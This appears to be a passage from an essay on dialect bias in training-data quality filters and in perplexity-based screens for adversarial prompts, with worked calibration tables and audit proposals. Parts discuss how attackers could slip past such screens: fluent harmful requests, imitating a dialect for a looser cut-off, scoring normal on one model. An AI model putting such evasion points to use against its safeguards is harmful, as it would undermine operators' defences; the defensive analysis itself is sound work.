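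Diversity-based selection asks what a document adds to the rest of the collection. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Spokes*, measure this by how each document would change the parameters of a small model. Two documents that would change them in the same direction are redundant. The diversity of a collection is

D = exp( −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ )

Here each λᵢ is the share of the variation that lies in one independent direction. The formula has the same form as perplexity and gives an effective number of directions. Four directions with equal shares give 4, while one direction with 97 per cent and three with 1 per cent each give about 1.2.

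The researchers selected text for this measure, for quality, or for both, and trained models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The averages over ten English benchmarks were:

| Selection | DCLM, heavily filtered | FineWeb, less filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.5 | 45.1 |
| Diversity | 52.9 | 45.6 |
| Quality | 53.0 | 44.6 |
| Both | 54.0 | 46.5 |

Selecting for diversity alone doesn't compare text with a corpus of good text, so it could favor writing in an unusual dialect. It could also favor unusual garbage, which may be why combining diversity with a quality score did best. That score comes from FineWeb-Edu's educational classifier, so the combination again favors the kinds of text the classifier rates highly. Lee and colleagues did not measure the effect on any dialect or register, and their gains from diversity alone are small and reported without error estimates.

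*Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found, by contrast, that for German, training several times on a small, strictly filtered subset consistently beat training once on a larger, less filtered mixture. Both results can hold, because a small subset chosen for quality may still be varied. But a developer who follows the German result without checking what the strict filter removed will repeat the filter's omissions on every pass.

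### Repairing an input screen

An operator can score each user message with a reference model trained on its language, and give each model its own cut-off. A language identifier would send a Polish message to the Polish model, for example. This should remove most of the penalty for not writing in English, but it doesn't help with dialects that share a language label, or with short or mixed-language messages that the identifier gets wrong.

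The operator could instead score each stretch of a message with several reference models and flag it only if all of them assign it a low probability. A sentence in Tagalog would pass because a model trained on Tagalog would predict it well, while an optimised attack string should get a low probability from every model. But each added model takes more computing time and gives attackers another chance to evade the filter, since a string needs to score as normal on only one model to pass.

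Calibration addresses the cut-off itself. Instead of setting it from harmful prompts, as Jain and colleagues and NVIDIA did, an operator can collect harmless messages from real traffic, divide them by group, and find the cut-off that flags 1 per cent of each group's messages. Suppose again that group B's log-perplexity averages one standard deviation above group A's. Suppose also that attacks average four standard deviations above group A's mean, with the same spread:

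| Cut-off | Group A wrongly flagged | Group B wrongly flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set for group A | 1% | 9.2% | 95% |
| Set for group B | 0.04% | 1% | 75% |

Using a different cut-off for each group would give both groups a rate of 1 per cent. But the operator would have to guess each user's group from the message, with dialect detectors that are often wrong, and an attacker could imitate group B to get the looser limit. Using group B's cut-off for everyone is simpler and less intrusive. The operator then needs group labels only for the calibration sample, which volunteers can provide. However, in this example the screen then misses a quarter of the unreadable attacks instead of a twentieth.

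That price is easier to accept if perplexity is only one signal among several. Jain and colleagues advised further checks on flagged prompts, and a second signal can change the odds considerably. Suppose that one message in 1,000 is an attack, that a perplexity flag is ten times as likely for an attack as for a harmless message, and that a flag from a content-based check is 40 times as likely:

| Evidence | Probability that the message is an attack |
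|---|---|
| Perplexity flag | 1% |
| Content flag | 4% |
| Both flags | 29% |

A message that both checks flag is still more likely to be harmless than not, so two flags justify a closer look rather than a suspended account. The last row is also accurate only if the two checks make independent mistakes. If both misjudge the same dialect, two flags on a message in that dialect are much weaker evidence.

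Fluent harmful requests pass the perplexity screen, so an operator who has the resources should run the content check on every message and add another check when perplexity is high. This does not correct the content check's own errors, including any bias against dialect.

### An audit of the rejected text

Developers can find out what a filter removes before they delete anything. They should take random samples of both the rejected and the kept text, because the rejected text alone cannot give a removal rate. Each sample should cover every language and source, and include pages just beyond the cut-off as well as extreme ones. People who speak the language or dialect then read the pages without knowing which sample they came from. In an example with 10 million pages, the result might be:

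| | Rejected | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Pages | 2 million | 8 million |
| Pages read | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Good pages in the dialect | 30 | 10 |
| Estimated total | 30,000 | 40,000 |

The filter removed 20 per cent of all pages but an estimated 43 per cent of the good pages in the dialect. Ten pages are a small basis for an estimate. Allowing for chance in the kept sample alone, the true figure could be anywhere from about 29 to 61 per cent, though that whole range is above 20 per cent.

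A sample of 2,000 documents is realistic. For *FineWeb2*, native speakers checked that many in each of three smaller languages, though they were confirming the language, not judging a quality filter. But if a dialect makes up 0.1 per cent of the text, 2,000 random documents would contain about two examples of it. The developer can add documents that a dialect detector selects, but these won't include any dialect text the detector fails to recognise.

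Paired test texts avoid this problem. Speakers write or choose texts in the dialect, then produce versions in the standard variety with the same content and similar length. The developer runs both versions through the filter. If it removes only the dialect version in 120 of 1,000 pairs and only the standard version in 20, the removal rate is 10 percentage points higher for the dialect, and topic cannot explain the difference. If the pairs are messages, they can also test an input screen. Deas and colleagues warn that collecting such text without the community's consent can create privacy risks, and recommend involving AAL speakers in the design.

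The audit should compare dialects, registers, sources and lengths, since any of these may explain a difference between two groups. It should also separate questions that readers answer consistently from those they don't. In Deas and colleagues' study, three AAL speakers agreed well on whether a text had features of AAL (0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and fairly well on whether a native speaker had written it (0.62). They hardly agreed on whether the text was appropriate for a model to generate (0.19). A majority vote on that last question would hide the disagreement, so the developer should publish each reader's answer.

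Some projects already publish part of what is needed. *BhashaKritika* gives the discard rate of each filter in each language. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) gives rates by source for a filter that measures how many of a page's five-character sequences also occur in longer Somali Wikipedia articles. The filter removed 15 per cent of the text overall, but 21 per cent of the Wikipedia pages and only 6 per cent of those from CC100, a web collection. The overall figure alone would not show that the filter removed the largest share from Wikipedia, the source it was built from.

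A fuller set of published numbers would be:

| Data filter | Input screen |
|---|---|
| Reference model, its training text and the cut-off | Reference model and how the operator set the cut-off |
| Removal rate by language, source, register and length | False positive rate by language, dialect and message length |
| Share of rejected pages that speakers judged good | Share of flagged messages that a later check released |
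| Results on matched dialect and standard texts | Results on matched dialect and standard messages |
| Task scores with and without the filter, including tasks in the dialect | Detection rate for each type of attack |

Each false positive rate should be reported with the number of texts used to measure it. If a screen flags 10 of 1,000 harmless messages, the true rate could be from about 0.5 to 1.8 per cent, and with 100 messages per group the operator could easily miss a doubling of the rate. An operator may reasonably keep the exact cut-off of an input screen private, because attackers could tune their strings to stay just below it. Publishing the false positive rates for each group would help attackers much less.
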